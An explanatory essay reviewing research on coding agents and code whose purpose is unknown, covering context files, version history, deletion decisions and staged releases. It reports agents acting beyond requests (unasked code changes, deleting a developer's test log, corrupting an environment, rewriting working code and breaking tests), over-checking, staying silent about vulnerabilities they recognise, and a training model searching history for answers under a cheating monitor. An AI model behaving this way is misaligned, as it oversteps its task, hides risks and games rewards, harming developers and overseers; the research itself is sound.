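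The agents often had the knowledge to avoid the bug. When the researchers asked three of the models to review the vulnerable code they had just written, the models identified the bug 69.9 percent of the time. When the researchers instead asked why they had written it that way, the models pointed to similar vulnerable code 76.5 percent of the time. But the agents rarely mentioned the danger without being asked. Claude Opus 5.5 raised it in 11.8 percent of its final messages about vulnerable code, and three of the five models never did.

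Telling agents to follow the project's style made them more likely to copy faults from existing code. Warning them not to bring in existing bugs reduced the copying, but in the web applications the warned agents also benefited less from good examples than agents told to follow the style. This makes it hard to write instructions for an agent, because many of the constraints in SWE-Shield are project conventions, and following conventions also spreads faults. To choose well between two existing patterns, an agent needs to know whether someone wrote each one for a reason, which the code often doesn't show.

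### Unrequested checks and unrequested tidying

Some of what agents add is harmless. *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines testing and checking beyond what a task needs, such as running a test again after it has passed. Four leading models overdid it in 64 to 98 percent of runs when the instructions did not specify how much to check, and in 3 to 21 percent when they did. Runs with extra checking succeeded about as often as the others but took about one and a half times as long.

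The agents seldom added defensive code, despite the paper's title. In at least 89 percent of the excessive runs, the first unnecessary command did not change the project's files. An extra run of the full test suite may be worth the time in a system that nobody working on it knows well.

Luo and colleagues offer an explanation that should also apply to unrecorded constraints. Developers commonly train these models by rewarding success at the task. After the required test has passed, running it again and submitting the work both lead to success, so the reward favors neither. Similarly, if no test depends on the two-second wait, an agent in training earns the same reward for keeping it as for deleting it. Luo and colleagues did not test this, but it is consistent with SWE-Shield's finding that passing tests and respecting constraints are nearly unrelated.

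Unrequested refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) carries more risk. *Refactoring Runaway* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,691 agent patches for 128 issues in Java projects. None of the issues asked for refactoring, but 21 percent of the patches included some. Human developers refactored in 37 percent of their patches for the same issues, and did more of it. The paper also describes an unusual case in which an agent that was supposed to remove three lines of unused code produced 16,881 lines of changes in 89 files.

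Agents' patches that included refactoring were less likely to compile than comparable patches without it, but they were not clearly less likely to resolve the issue. Developers who know a system may be better at judging which refactoring is safe, which would make it less risky for them to refactor while fixing an issue. The study did not test this, and its models date from 2024 and 2025, so current agents may behave differently.

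### What developers saw when they worked with agents

In these experiments, nobody who knew the project was on hand. *Sharp Tools* (Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 Microsoft developers who, in early 2025, used a Cursor agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 33 open issues in projects they had contributed to before. They dropped four issues for unrelated reasons and resolved 16 of the other 29.

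The agents repeatedly lacked tacit knowledge that the developers had. One developer saw that a test run was taking unusually long and knew from experience that the tests were failing, while the agent kept waiting. Other knowledge was easy to put into words, such as "Usually we don't set an upperbound", but developers tended to supply it after a first attempt had gone wrong. They resolved 14 of the 22 issues where they gave the agent such knowledge and two of the seven where they gave none. These numbers are small, and the developers chose what to say, so easier issues may account for some of the gap.

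The agent also did things nobody had asked for. It changed code after 38 percent of the prompts that did not seek a code change. One developer liked this because the agent had anticipated the next step. Another was reading a test log when the agent ran new tests unprompted, which deleted the log. A third had to give up on an issue after a long series of the agent's commands corrupted the programming environment.

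METR's better-known trial from the same year randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task, and experienced developers took 19 percent longer when they could use it. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest, and a later METR update suggests that the benefit of AI has grown. Today's agents can work for hours without a person watching, so a developer may no longer be there to notice that the tests are taking too long.

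### When an agent inherits its own changes

Most experiments end when the agent submits its patch, but in a real project the next contributor has to build on it. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 sequences of three successive changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. Agents made the second and third changes twice, once starting from code in which the project's developers had made the earlier changes and once from code in which the same agent had made them. Each change was made in a new session, so only the code carried over.

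The researchers tested five agent systems with two models each, in 1,996 pairs of runs. Agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own earlier work. When the tests for earlier tasks also had to pass, success fell 14 points, from 33.6 to 19.6 percent. On the first task of each sequence, where both runs in a pair start from the same code, the difference was under two points and in the opposite direction.

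Most of the damage came from faults that agents had left in the code during earlier tasks. In two-thirds of the runs that built on an agent's own changes, the starting code failed at least one test for an earlier task. The agents could not see those tests, and nothing told them in the new session that the earlier work was incomplete. Only 1.9 percent of these runs ended with every test passing. In one project, an agent failed the first task because it split some input into lines incorrectly. An agent in a later session reused that logic and failed the second task too.

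When the inherited code passed all the earlier tests, the disadvantage disappeared. Agents did about as well starting from their own code as from the developers', so Pan and colleagues conclude that agent-written code is not in itself harder to build on. This is encouraging, but half of the projects had fewer than about 1,750 lines of Python, and three changes is a short history. The researchers also judged the inherited code by tests, so code that broke a constraint no test covered would have counted as sound.

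### Twice the changes with no higher share of reverts

The best evidence against alarm comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. AI came to write about 90 percent of the company's pull requests, and the number per developer doubled. The share later reverted (undone by another change) did not rise. By one estimate, reverts per developer grew 1.4-fold while all pull requests grew 1.8-fold. If AI-written changes had often broken something obvious, we would expect that share to have risen.

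It also covers far more real work than any of the experiments. The company's developers presumably knew much of their code and could explain it to the agents, and the company could choose which tasks to hand over. An experiment that deliberately withholds a constraint measures what happens when the knowledge is missing, but not how often it is missing in practice. Agents could break many hidden constraints in a benchmark and still cause few failures at a firm where experienced people choose the tasks.

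Still, a revert happens only if someone notices a problem, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo the change. Each step may have become less likely. At this company, the workload per reviewer roughly doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comments doubled and automated review replaced some human review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* warns that the company's acceptance rate for pull requests is weak evidence of quality once review is lenient or automated. Revert rates have a similar weakness, because people who read less of the code have fewer chances to notice problems.

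Attention to code seems to have fallen elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. A person other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests without visible signs of AI use. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with such signs. By June 2026, reviewers were writing 36 percent as many comments per line on AI-assisted changes as they had on changes in early 2024, before these tools were in use. Comments on other changes also fell, to 46 percent of the early 2024 level, though some of those changes may have involved AI that left no trace.

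A count of reverts also misses faulty changes that nobody has noticed yet. Debian's weak keys went unnoticed for twenty months, and during that time the change that caused them would have counted as a success. The longer a faulty change stays in place, the more code people build on it, and the harder it becomes to undo cleanly. Agents also make it easy to write a new fix instead of reverting. If the shop's engineers discover the double charges in March and restore the two-second wait as part of an ordinary bug fix, the company will record one more merged pull request and no revert.

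## Recovering reasons from version history and documents

Before deleting the two-second wait, an engineer can often find out why it is there, if someone wrote the reason down. The usual method is to start from the line of code and trace it back through the version history to the discussion behind it. Recent experiments have tested how much this information helps coding agents.

### Tracing a puzzling line

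Suppose the wait is a line that reads `sleep(2)`. Most projects track their history with a program called Git, whose `git blame` command shows the last commit that changed each line of a file. For this line, it shows a commit with the message "Run formatter". An automatic tool had tidied the spacing of the whole file, so the commit doesn't show why the wait was added.

Git can look past such commits by ignoring changes in spacing, skipping commits that the team has listed as only reformatting, and following lines moved from another file. The engineer can then trace the payment code to commits made before the formatter ran and before a reorganisation moved the code to a new folder. This works less well if a colleague rewrote the code while moving it, because Git does not record moves and infers them from matching text.

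The next step is to search the history for the text of the line. The command `git log -S` lists the commits that changed how often a piece of text occurs, and the oldest of them is usually where the text first appeared. Unlike `git blame`, it can find lines that someone has since deleted. However, it can't trace a line back past a change in the searched text. If the line originally read `wait(2000)`, with the time in milliseconds, a search for `sleep(2)` ends at the commit that changed the units, and the engineer must then search for the older text.

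Eventually she reaches a commit from 2017 with the message "Wait before retrying (PAY-88)". It shows the author's name, the date and whatever else the author changed at the same time. Even if the message were empty, a change to the bank connection in the same commit would be a clue. In the pull request, she may find reviewers discussing the unique labels that the bank ignored. Issue PAY-88 in the team's issue tracker describes a customer who paid twice, and it links to a postmortem that explains when the bank does this. Even this complete record doesn't show whether the bank still behaves that way, so she would have to ask the bank or run a test against it.

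Any of these links can be missing. Many teams squash a pull request when they merge it, which can turn thirty small commits into one with a message such as "Payment improvements". The pull request's page usually still lists the original commits, but the company may lose that page if it moves to another hosting service. If the company has changed issue trackers, PAY-88 may lead nowhere, or to an unrelated issue that now has the same number. The team may have made the decision in a chat channel whose messages the company deletes after 90 days. When Alibaba's Qwen Team turned real pull requests into training tasks for AI models, some task descriptions referred to private Slack discussions that an agent could not read, according to *The Verification Horizon* (2026).

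AI agents can partly recover the separate commits that are lost when a series is squashed into one. In *AtomicCommitBench*, Lin, Zhou and Li (2026) squashed 800 series of commits from ten Python projects and asked four agents to divide each result into commits again. A perfect match with the original commits scored 1, and a random grouping scored about 0. The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.4, scored 0.46. A lower score does not always indicate a mistake, because developers could reasonably have divided the same change in other ways. Newer models may do better, but even a perfect grouping would not recover the original commit messages.

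### Whether history helps agents fix bugs

Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *HAFixAgent*, gave a repair agent information from the last commit that changed the faulty lines. They treated this commit as a rough guide to the bug's origin, although it may have only reformatted the lines. When a bug consisted only of missing code, there was no faulty line to trace, so they used a nearby line instead. Such bugs made up 29 percent of the 854 Java bugs and 13 percent of the 501 Python bugs they studied.

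The agent tried each bug once without history and once with each of three kinds of history: the names of functions in the files the commit had changed, the faulty function before and after the commit, and the commit's full edits. None included the commit's message, so the experiment tests whether old code helps an agent but does not show whether old explanations would.

The table gives the share of bugs for which the agent's repair passed all tests, using whichever kind of history did best in each case. "Exact location" means the researchers told the agent which lines the developers had changed to fix the bug. "Estimated location" means a tool picked ten suspicious lines, which included one of those lines for only about 30 percent of bugs.

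| Model and language | Exact location, no history | Exact location, best history | Estimated location, no history | Estimated location, best history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Java | 61.1% | 63.8% | 56.3% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Python | 74.5% | 75.2% | 57.9% | 63.7% |
| Devstral-Small-2, Java | 25.5% | 38.6% | 34.0% | 37.0% |
| Devstral-Small-2, Python | 31.9% | 43.3% | 41.6% | 44.3% |
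| Qwen3-Coder-Next, Java | 15.1% | 24.8% | 10.5% | 17.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, Python | 18.2% | 24.0% | 15.0% | 14.1% |

Version history helped the two weaker models a great deal when they were given the bug's exact location, but it made little difference to DeepSeek, the strongest of the three. With estimated locations, only Qwen's improvement on the Java bugs was statistically significant. Shi and colleagues suspect that a wrong location leads to an unrelated commit, which misleads the weaker models.

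They also report a much larger gain. DeepSeek fixed 684 of the Java bugs in at least one of its three attempts with history, compared with 522 in its single attempt without. But an agent will probably fix more bugs in three attempts than in one, with or without history, so this comparison is only weak evidence that history helps.

In one repair, a function in pandas, a Python library for data analysis, had lost a default setting. The agent noticed the missing default when it saw the earlier version, and restored it. Such direct recoveries were rare. More often, the old commit only helped the agent find the right part of the code.

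Agents also had written explanations in *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers collected 453 large changes in which agents had broken previously passing tests. They had an AI model split each change into smaller commits, each with one purpose and a message describing it. Their system also checked that the project's tests could still load after every commit.

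This check lets `git bisect`, a standard Git command, find the commit that broke a test. The command tests a version halfway through the series, then halfway through the part that must contain the fault, and so on. Linux kernel developers require the kernel to build and run after every patch in a series for the same reason.

Other agents then tried to repair the broken tests without breaking any more. With the commits and the bisect result, Qwen3-Coder-Next's success rate rose from 26.9 to 31.3 percent, and that of a second model, Nemotron, rose from 30.8 to 36.0 percent. Four more models each tried 150 of the changes once. Two improved, DeepSeek-V4-Flash stayed at 61.3 percent, and GPT-6-Luna fell from 50.0 to 48.7 percent. All six models fixed the original failures more often, but five also broke other tests more often.

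In one case, an agent added a call that marks part of an XML document as processed, but put it too early, so the call erased data the program still needed. A repair agent without the history deleted the call, which fixed one test and broke three others. A repair agent with the history learned from the commit message what the call was for and moved it later. But commit messages can also mislead. In another project, the message for a faulty commit described some deleted line breaks as "redundant". One agent worked out that it should restore them, then doubted itself because of the message until it ran out of steps.

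A model wrote all these commit messages afterwards from the changes and the surrounding code, so they were guesses about what each change was for. As such messages become common, an engineer who traces a line back to its first commit may mistake a guess for the author's reason.

### When the history contains the answer

Many tasks for training and testing coding agents come from bugs that developers have already fixed. Researchers restore the code to its state before the fix and ask the agent to fix the bug. If the repository still contains later commits, the agent can look up the original fix and copy it.

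The Qwen Team treats searching a repository's history as a possible form of cheating. During training, one of its models searched the history in 21 percent of its attempts. Those attempts succeeded slightly less often than average (57 versus 60 percent), and the team had already removed every commit made after the original pull request. The team also introduced a monitor that cuts an agent's reward for suspicious steps, such as searching for the original pull request or looking up commit identifiers. On three benchmarks, the share of attempts with such steps fell from 38 to 1 percent, while the share that solved the task without them rose from 40 to 61 percent.

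Looking up a commit is also an ordinary step in finding out why a puzzling line of code exists. A model that loses reward for it in training might avoid it in real work, where the history contains reasons for the code rather than answers to the task. This is only a possibility, because the benchmarks in *The Verification Horizon* count solved tasks and shortcuts, not how well an agent looks up reasons.

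Test environments differ in how much history they remove. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, removed only the later commits, so his agents could still read older explanations. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, deleted the whole history from the 138 tasks they created. Lin and colleagues also withheld all of it, but in their test the history was the answer. These studies are too few to show which practice is most common. Removing only the later commits seems better where possible, because it hides the answer but keeps the older reasons, and a test without any history cannot measure how well an agent uses it.

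### Meta's 59 context files

A team can also put the important facts in a context file, where an agent will see them without searching. Meta did this for the data-processing system that has the "deprecated" values nobody may delete, using more than 50 AI agents, each with a narrow job.

Two agents mapped the system, and eleven others read every file. For each module, the eleven answered five questions: what it configures, how people usually change it, which non-obvious patterns break the build, how it depends on other modules, and what tribal knowledge its comments contain. Two more agents turned the answers into 59 context files, which cover more than 4,100 source files. Each context file is 25 to 35 lines long and lists common commands, the three to five most important source files, the non-obvious patterns, and links to related context files. Agents load a context file only when it is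 relevant to the task.

AI critics reviewed the drafts in three rounds while other agents made corrections, and the average score rose from 3.65 to 4.20 out of 5. Additional agents tried more than 55 test questions, and Meta verified that every file path in the documents exists. Every few weeks, automated jobs recheck the paths, look for code that no context file covers, rerun the critics and repair outdated references.

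These checks should catch a wrong path but are less likely to catch a wrong reason for an engineer's choice, because a critic that reads the same code as the writer has no independent way to learn the reason. Meta lists no step in which an engineer who knows the system confirms what the files contain.

In preliminary tests on six tasks, agents with the context files used about 40 percent fewer tool calls. Meta also reports that getting guidance on complex work now takes about 30 minutes, down from about two days of research and talking to engineers. Six tasks is a very small sample, and neither figure measures whether the agents made fewer harmful changes.

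### What context files change

Gloaguen and colleagues measured success directly by running four agents on 300 SWE-bench tasks and on their own 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers maintained context files. With AI-generated context files, success fell by 0.5 percent on SWE-bench and 2 percent on the new tasks, while costs rose by 20 and 23 percent. With the developers' own files, success rose by 2.4 percent and costs by up to 19 percent. All the changes in success were small enough to be due to chance.

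The agents did follow the context files. When a file mentioned the package manager uv, they used it an average of 1.6 times per task, and otherwise they almost never used it. But they also searched and tested more, which cost money, and the general overviews in the files did not help them find the right code sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend leaving out generated files for now and limiting handwritten ones to requirements that the project's other documentation doesn't already cover.

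Meta responded to such academic findings by arguing that AI models have already been trained on famous open-source projects, so context files add nothing there. That could explain the SWE-bench result, but it is less convincing for the 138 tasks from niche projects. Context files could still help with private code that has many odd rules, like Meta's, but neither side has tested this properly.

Khatri's results are consistent with those of the larger study. He ran Claude Code and Codex on 17 real tasks with no context file, with the whole file in view, and with notes the agent could look up. Across the three conditions, Claude Code solved 53 to 56 percent of its tasks and Codex solved 53 to 59 percent. The study is so small that it would often miss even a large effect. But in attempts that nearly succeeded, Khatri found errors in design and coding rather than missing facts that a context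 file could have supplied.

One warning did seem useful. The context file for opshin, a compiler, includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. When Claude Code could see this warning, it ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and took about a quarter less time. Only five tasks involved opshin, so this could be chance, but an agent could otherwise learn this sort of operating knowledge only by running the suite and waiting.

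Both studies counted a task as solved if the tests passed, so neither could have detected the value of a note explaining the two-second wait. The SWE-Gate experiment did test for constraints, and agents met them more often when someone had stated them. So there is good evidence against writing general overviews, but much less against writing one line about the bank.

### Instruction files that are out of date

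That line has to stay correct. Gholinejad examined 452 of the most popular public repositories and found a context file for agents in nearly half of them. In a typical file that named paths in the repository, between 9.5 and 22 percent of those paths did not exist, depending on how he counted. For 24 days, even the repository for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had a context file with an instruction to update a document that someone had already deleted.

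Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, tested what agents do when a context file and the code disagree. They built 40 small Python projects with working code and passing tests. In each project, the existing code consistently followed one set of conventions and the context file prescribed another. For instance, the file might tell agents to report progress with Python's `print` command when all the existing code used a logging system. The experiment covered 16 kinds of choice, each in both directions, so a model's own preferences could not explain the result.

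The agents then had to add a feature that involved four or five of these choices. The request did not mention conventions. Claude Code, running Sonnet 5.5, and Codex, running GPT-6 Sol, followed the outdated file in 90.1 percent of their choices and the code in 4.2 percent. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs and usually followed the file anyway. Codex mentioned it in only two of 80 runs. In 20 runs, it changed working code to follow the outdated file, which broke the project's own tests in all but three cases.

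Xu and Wu blame the way agents receive the two sources. The agent software presents a context file as user instructions and code as tool output. Developers train models to give instructions priority over tool output so that an attacker cannot take control of an agent by hiding commands in a web page. As a result, an outdated description in a context file also takes priority over the code it describes.

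The remedy was to add one sentence to the user's instruction file, directing agents to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when the documentation and the code disagree, and to report every inconsistency they find. With this sentence, 91.4 percent of choices matched the code. Neither agent rewrote existing code, all the tests passed, and both agents reported the conflicts they found in all 160 runs.

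### When the code is the wrong guide

In all of those projects, the context file was wrong and the code was right. On a real team, the file may be right and the code out of date. Suppose the shop decides to store prices as whole cents because its old format causes rounding errors. The engineers put the new rule in the context file and spend a year converting the code. For most of that year, most of the code contradicts the file, and an agent that follows the code will keep writing prices in the old format. Existing code can also be insecure, and Sun and colleagues found that agents readily copy its faults.

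Xu and Wu distinguish between rules for the agent, such as running the tests before each commit, and descriptions of the code, such as which logging system it uses. An agent can check descriptions against the code, but often can't check rules that way. For example, a context file that forbids deleting Meta's "deprecated" values would be right, even though the label in the code seems to contradict it. It would be safer to give the code priority over the file only where the file describes the code.

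Dates can help with the remaining cases. If the team added the line about whole cents last month and the surrounding code is five years old, the line is probably a new rule. If the code changed after the last edit to the file, the file is probably out of date, although someone who never read the rule may have written the newer code. Reporting the conflict is useful whichever side is wrong, because it lets someone who knows the system settle it. The Amazon engineer who acted on advice from an outdated wiki might have benefited from such a report.

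### Facts spread over many systems

Some reasons are not in the repository. A promise to a customer or an agreement with another team may be in a contract, a support ticket or a recorded call. *Era by Eon* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents find such facts in a simulated company with 250 customers, 3,000 support tickets, 3,506 recorded calls and 2,367 documents.

One question was what discount a customer was owed for poor service. The discount field in the contract record contained a zero, but on a recorded call a salesperson had promised five percentage points for each month in which the customer opened an urgent ticket, up to 15. The customer had opened urgent tickets in four different months, so the right answer was 15 percent. To find it, an agent had to find the promise among the calls, then count the tickets in another system and check the contract dates.

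The researchers tested six models in two agent programs, with three attempts at each of eight questions. Claude Fable 5.1 did best, with 18 correct answers out of 24, and GPT-6 Astra got up to 13. The other four models never got more than six. Writing and running code had greatly helped strong models with questions whose rules were all written down, but it did not help here.

Agents did worst when several records looked right and only small details showed which one the company relied on. In one case, the issue tracker contained two plans for future work, one of which had stopped changing. In another, a customer had received three offers, only one of which was still valid on the day of signing. Across 72 attempts at these two questions, the agents gave one correct answer. The four strongest agents searched less on these questions than on any others and never said that they didn't know. They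 seem to have stopped searching once they found a plausible record.

Gruenbaum and colleagues used only one simulated company and did not test people on the same questions, so the results do not show whether a new employee would do better. They suggest giving agents a written store of the facts that employees learn in their first weeks, but have not yet tested this.

An agent tracing the reason for the two-second wait could stop too early in the same way. If an old design document attributes the wait to a limit on how often the bank accepts requests, the agent may accept that explanation and remove the wait once the bank lifts the limit, without opening the postmortem about the double charges.

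## Deciding whether to change code whose purpose is unknown

If a search through the history doesn't explain the two-second wait, the engineer still has to decide what to do about it. Under Chesterton's rule, she would leave it alone until she knew what it was for. The rule is simple, but it leaves out how much she would gain by removing the wait and how bad the failure would be. A short calculation can include both.

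### When a search is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that the code has a live reason, meaning one that still holds. Let L be the loss from removing the code despite a live reason, and B the benefit of removing it. A search costs c and has chance q of finding a live reason if there is one. Keeping the code has a value of $0.

Someone who removes the code at once always gains B and loses L with chance p. On average, that is worth:

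B − pL

Someone who searches first finds a live reason with chance pq and keeps the code. Otherwise she removes it, so she gains B with chance 1 − pq. With chance p(1 − q), there is a live reason but the search misses it, and she loses L. She pays for the search either way, so this plan is worth:

(1 − pq)B − p(1 − q)L − c

Subtracting the first value from the second leaves pq(L − B) − c. Searching first is therefore better than removing at once when:

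pq(L − B) > c

The left side is the chance that the search prevents a mistake, multiplied by the amount saved each time it does.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the engineer thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the reason for the wait still applies. If it does, removing the wait would cause double charges that cost the shop $200,000. A faster checkout is worth $2,000. A search would cost $150 of her time and, if the reason still applies, would find it 60 percent of the time. Removing the wait without searching has an expected value of $2,000 − 0.05 × $200,000, or −$8,000. If the shop made 1,000 changes like this, it would gain $2 million and lose about $10 million.

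Searching and then removing the wait unless a reason turns up is worth −$2,210, which is much better than removing it at once but worse than keeping it. A search that finds nothing only lowers the chance of a live reason from 5 percent to p(1 − q)/(1 − pq), or about 2.1 percent. Removal pays only if the chance is below B/L, which is 1 percent here. So she should keep the wait even if the search finds nothing, and with these figures she might as well skip the search and save the $150.

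The table shows how the answer shifts when one figure changes and the others stay the same.

| Change to the example | Remove at once | Search, then remove unless a reason turns up | Keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −$8,000 | −$2,210 | $0 |
| A staged release cuts the loss to $20,000 | $1,000 | $1,390 | $0 |
| The benefit is $20,000 | $10,000 | $15,250 | $0 |
| The search finds a live reason 90 percent of the time | −$8,000 | $760 | $0 |
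| The chance of a live reason is 0.5 percent | $1,000 | $1,444 | $0 |

An engineer can usually estimate the benefit and the cost of a search fairly well, and past incidents give some idea of the loss, but the two probabilities are mostly guesses. The 60 percent for q may be too high, because the Microsoft developers whom Ko and her colleagues watched gave up or postponed such searches more often than they found an answer, though some of that code may have had no reason to find. It is easier to judge whether p is above or below the 1 percent threshold than to choose an exact number.

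The calculation also leaves out the possibility of learning from the search that the reason for the wait no longer applies, for example because the bank has replaced its computers. That would justify removing the wait far better than finding nothing would.

Coding agents make searching cheaper. With the example's probabilities, a $150 search before a removal is worthwhile only if the loss exceeds the benefit by more than $5,000. If an agent could do an equally good search for $3, the threshold would fall to $100. But an agent that reads only the repository will miss what a colleague could have told it, so its q may be lower.

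### Objections to Chesterton's rule

People often complain that the rule favours inertia, because anyone can defend old code by pointing out that nobody understands it. The chapter on retiring old systems in Google's book on software engineering starts from the premise that code is a liability because somebody has to maintain it. The chapter warns that the costs of leaving a system running are harder to see than the cost of removing it.

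This is a good reason to estimate B carefully. If the wait costs the shop $2,000 a year and would otherwise stay for ten years, the benefit of removing it is closer to $20,000, and removing it is worthwhile even without a search. Keeping code can also be dangerous, as it was on Ariane 5, and in such cases keeping it is worth less than the $0 assumed. But Google's chapter also says that a system is not obsolete just because it is old.

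Another objection is that some code never had a purpose. *TRIM* (2026) examined how agents repair bugs by trying one edit after another until the tests pass, and found that the agents often leave exploratory edits in the final patch. A later reader could spend an afternoon looking for the purpose of a line that was only a failed attempt at a fix.

The chance 1 − p already covers code that never had a reason, along with code whose reason has lapsed. But code that had no reason at first can acquire one later. Google's chapter cites Hyrum's law, which holds that the more users a system has, the more likely it is that some of them rely on behaviour nobody promised. If the shop's slow database search happens to prevent double charges, there is now a reason to keep it, even though its author never intended that effect.

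*Chesterton's Fence is no more*, a blog post by a programmer, argues that AI has given programmers less reason to assume that existing code has a purpose. Its example is a function that reads from a database and, if the connection fails, tries again after longer and longer waits. The programmer would once have assumed that someone added the waits after an incident, but in this case a language model had written the code and overcomplicated a simple call. The post recommends writing better tests and treating any behaviour without a test as unnecessary and safe to remove.

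The argument justifies a lower p for code known to come from an AI model. At 0.5 percent, removing the shop's two-second wait would be worthwhile. But the recommendation about tests goes too far, because the wait has no test either. The recommendation would work only for a team that had already written tests for every behaviour that matters, and a team can't write those tests if it doesn't know what its code is for.

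### Agents that delete too little or too much

*Chesterton's Thicket, an LLM code anti pattern*, another blog post, makes the opposite complaint, that agents assume all existing code is there for a reason, even a feature that someone added yesterday and now wants to replace. Each session adds a few constraints, later sessions preserve them, and the code fills up with restrictions that nobody needs.

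There is good evidence that agents leave too much code in place. *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) compared patches by five leading models with the developers' patches for the same SWE-bench issues. On 197 issues that all five models solved, their patches kept an average of 28 to 35 percent of the lines the developers had deleted. In 29 percent of all passing patches, the model kept the old code and added a condition to bypass it.

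The usual tests rarely detect when a patch keeps old code that the developers deleted. Ebrahimi and colleagues added a check to 34 issues that failed if a particular piece of old code was still there, and the success rate of four newer models fell from 63.2 to 41.9 percent. Some of the patches that failed this check may have been sound, since the developers' deletion was not necessarily the only correct repair.

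Excessive caution about old code does not seem to explain why agents fail to delete it, because an agent that kept code out of caution should delete it when told to. Ebrahimi and colleagues created 200 tasks that required only deletion, and found that an explicit instruction to delete made little difference to GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate. When they gave the model the exact lines to delete, it succeeded 80.5 percent of the time, and most of its remaining failures came from deleting too much or adding code. Agents can also be too ready to delete code. Wynter found that agents cleared a fault by deleting the new feature that contained it.

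Logging code records what a program is doing. *Towards Automatically Pruning Logging Code with Coding Agents* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 735 removals of logging code in 164 open-source projects. The most common reason was to simplify the code (31 percent), followed by changed product requirements (17 percent) and redesigned error handling (12 percent). Developers made 8 percent of the removals to reduce noise or duplication. For another 8 percent, the researchers could not determine the reason even after reading the code, the commit messages and any discussion.

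It can be sensible to break Chesterton's rule when keeping the code does visible harm and restoring it would be easy, as in one removal from vLLM, a project that runs language models. vLLM has an option to stop logging users' requests, but some requests still appeared in the log. A developer traced them to two lines that ignored the option, wrote that it was "unclear" why that part of the program was exempt, and deleted both lines.

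Yuan and colleagues then turned 387 of the removals into tasks for agents, instructing them to remove some logging code without specifying which lines. Eight combinations of agent and model made the same removal as the developers, without touching unrelated code, in 11 to 20 percent of tasks. They removed logging the developers had kept in 50 to 65 percent of tasks, and kept logging the developers had removed in 39 to 54 percent. A choice that differs from the developers' isn't always wrong, but the agents differed too often in both directions to have a simple bias towards caution.

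The researchers also gave two of the combinations the commit message and discussion from the original removal. With these texts, one combination's rate of matching the developers rose from 11.1 to 22.2 percent, and the other's rose from 19.6 to 28.2 percent. The texts included the developers' reasons for removing the code, so they gave the agents part of the answer. The result does not show how much an agent would gain from knowing why someone added the code.

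### Learning by careful removal

When the records don't explain why code exists, engineers often log whether anyone uses it before deleting it. Norman (2023) described how Google does this with a system called Sensenmann. Whenever an internal program runs, Google records its name and the time. If a program has not run for a long time, Sensenmann proposes deleting it and sends the change to engineers for review. When Norman wrote, the system had deleted nearly 5 percent of Google's C++ code.

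Sensenmann does not count test runs as use, because an unused program that still has tests would otherwise never be deleted. Engineers can also exempt programs, such as those that run where Google can't log them. A small team can do something similar by hand. In *Strategic Code Deletion*, Feathers suggests putting a marker in the suspect code that records each time the code runs, then checking periodically for markers that have recorded no runs.

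*Automating dead code cleanup* (2023), Meta's companion post to *Automating data removal*, describes a system that combines such logs with an analysis of which code refers to which. The system also searches for names in plain text, because some programs build references while they run. It deleted more than 100 million lines of code in five years. Reviewers caught some mistakes, but a few wrong deletions reached the live systems.

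Another method is to switch something off before deleting it, so that anyone who needs it will complain while it is still easy to restore. Meta's *Automating data removal* (2023) describes this approach for stored data. When a type of data appears unused, the system notifies the team responsible and waits for objections. It then blocks all reading and writing for a period as a dry run before deleting the data, with backups as a last resort.

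Microsoft engineers ran what they called the "Scream Test", in which they turned off servers that seemed idle and waited to see who complained. According to Microsoft's *Moving from a ‘Scream Test’ to holistic lifecycle management*, about 15 percent of all machines were unused, many more than the engineers had expected. Google's book recommends a gentler method for systems that are about to close, with announced outages that grow longer over the weeks or months before the shutdown. These outages often reveal unknown users while there is still time to help them move.

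A staged release applies a change to a small share of traffic first and lets engineers reverse it quickly. In an example from Google's *Canarying Releases*, a faulty version fails 20 percent of the requests it receives but gets only 5 percent of traffic, so the overall failure rate is 1 percent. Engineers compare the new version with the old one over the same period and withdraw it if it does noticeably worse.

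CloudKitchens, which processes restaurant orders, uses this method for over 80 percent of its releases. Dauginis and Chen, in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, report that the method blocked more than 1,100 bad releases in the third quarter of 2025. According to Davidovich and Chamley's *Canary analysis*, the navigation company Waze estimates that staged releases can prevent a quarter of all its incidents, including most of those that users notice. These figures don't measure how much the average loss shrinks, so the tenfold cut in the payment example remains a guess.

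A team needs a working way to reverse the change, and it can confirm this only by testing it before an emergency. Knight Capital made its losses worse by returning seven servers to an older version. Restoring the old code also doesn't undo what the faulty version did. If the shop puts the two-second wait back within five minutes, it still has to refund the customers it charged twice.

### Failures that careful removal misses

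The wait matters only when the bank's connection falters, so a staged release while the connection is steady would not reveal the fault. Suppose the loss is $20,000 if the staged release reveals the fault and the full $200,000 if it doesn't. Removing the wait without a search then breaks even only if the release reveals the fault about 89 percent of the time. If the connection falters at random about four times a year, a one-week trial has roughly a 7 percent chance of including one of those times. The trial would have to last more than six months to reach 89 percent. Deliberately interrupting the connection during a few small charges to the real bank would be much quicker.

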